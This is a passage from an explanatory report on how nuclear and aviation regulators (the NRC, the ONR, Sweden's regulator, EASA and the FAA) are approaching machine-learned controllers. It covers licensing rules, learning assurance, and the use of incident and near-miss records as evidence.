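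The NRC (2026) announced that its workshop on 15 September would cover regulatory considerations as well as the agency's own use of AI. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* mostly describes the agency's own use, and includes no new rule or guidance on learned control. The agency expects to publish a revised AI strategy within months. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said that the NRC needs to understand what a licensee's AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail.

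Trials have begun with less demanding uses. Nuclear Engineering International reports that researchers at Argonne National Laboratory are putting an AI system at an experimental facility through a full regulatory review. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a related exercise with Argonne on equipment monitoring. People may have more time to respond to an error in monitoring than to an error in control.

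In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox, in which companies and regulators worked through proposals before anyone applied for permission. They considered AI for planning maintenance and for guiding robots in confined spaces, and used mock safety cases to find difficulties. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that they recommended introducing AI in phases. They also advised that owners who move a system to a new operation should assume its existing training data are no longer adequate. This advice sensibly complements resetting the test count after retraining, because a change in the plant can invalidate evidence even if the model stays the same.

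Håkansson and Blackett (2025) reviewed the literature in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, which Sweden's regulator commissioned. They found that most machine-learning work on plant operation and maintenance relied on simulated data, and warned that the lack of a clear route to a licence could delay safety-critical uses. The regulator does not necessarily share their conclusions. In its foreword, it saw no need for specific further action in the short term beyond following developments and spreading knowledge among its staff.

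The clearest new rule, the NRC's Part 53, concerns people rather than AI. The NRC finalised these alternative licensing rules for advanced reactors more than a year before its legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and they took effect on 29 April 2026. Applicants must assess risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or a combination, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

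Part 53 has a category for plants that can meet the safety criteria without human action in the accidents analysed. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. A learned controller might suit such a plant, because passive or conventional equipment would provide the protection and the accident analysis would not have to rely on the controller. But the controller could still make faults more frequent, and the plant would have less reason to keep people who could notice the increase.

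### Aviation's proposals

Aviation regulators accept software without a measured failure rate. Instead, developers trace every requirement to code, and for the most critical software they test the code's logic in great detail. These methods work poorly for a neural network, because a few lines of code run the network and its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training.

The European regulator, EASA, calls its substitute learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and measures performance on data kept out of training. EASA published a formal proposal along these lines in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Its 2024 concept paper covered models trained on examples and left reinforcement learning for later, so it would not have covered the policy at the ENEOS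 chemical plant.

The American regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in 2024 that distinguishes models frozen before use from those that keep learning in service. ARP6983, an industry standard for developing learned aircraft components, was still a draft in 2025.

These proposals go further than the nuclear regulators' joint paper in specifying evidence about the learned component itself. Aviation perhaps needs such evidence more, since no trip can stop an aircraft in flight. But good performance on unseen data is still a test result, and it takes a very large number of tests to show that a failure is very rare.

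The documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's Part 53 | Binding on applicants who choose it | Sets conditions for a licence |
| NRC regulatory guides | Guidance | Describe one acceptable way to meet a rule; applicants may propose another |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Grades safety functions and development methods |
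| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report | Suggests methods |
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators | Neither requirement nor guidance | Indicates how the regulators think |
| EASA's November 2025 proposal | Consultation draft | Binds nobody as a draft |

### Evidence from incidents and near misses

Tests and safety cases cover situations that somebody anticipated. Reports from operating plants can reveal situations that nobody anticipated, often before anyone is hurt. At Barsebäck in 1992, insulation clogged the cooling strainers within about an hour, although the plant's safety analysis had allowed at least ten hours. The reactor was not damaged, but the Swedish regulator shut down five reactors with similar strainers until their owners had modified them. In 1996 the NRC asked the owners of American boiling-water reactors to deal with the same problem, and they installed much larger strainers,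 a change that no test of the old design had prompted.

Near misses also accumulate faster than accidents. If a controller needs its trip once in 10,000 hours, as the safety case above allows, a fleet of 100 such plants should report about 88 demands on the trip a year, or 7 a month. If the fleet reports 25 in the first month, the owners have strong evidence that the safety case is wrong. They will probably have it before the first accident, which would take about four months on average even at that higher rate.

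This works only if people report the demands. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Nobody knows how many events go unreported, so an automatic record of every trip is better than these reports for calculating rates. The reports are more useful for learning what people saw and why they acted.

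For a learned controller, the record also needs the model version and the inputs from the minutes before the event. Engineers can then replay the event to each new version and check that it responds correctly. They should also vary the details, because a model trained on one recorded incident may learn to handle that incident and little else.
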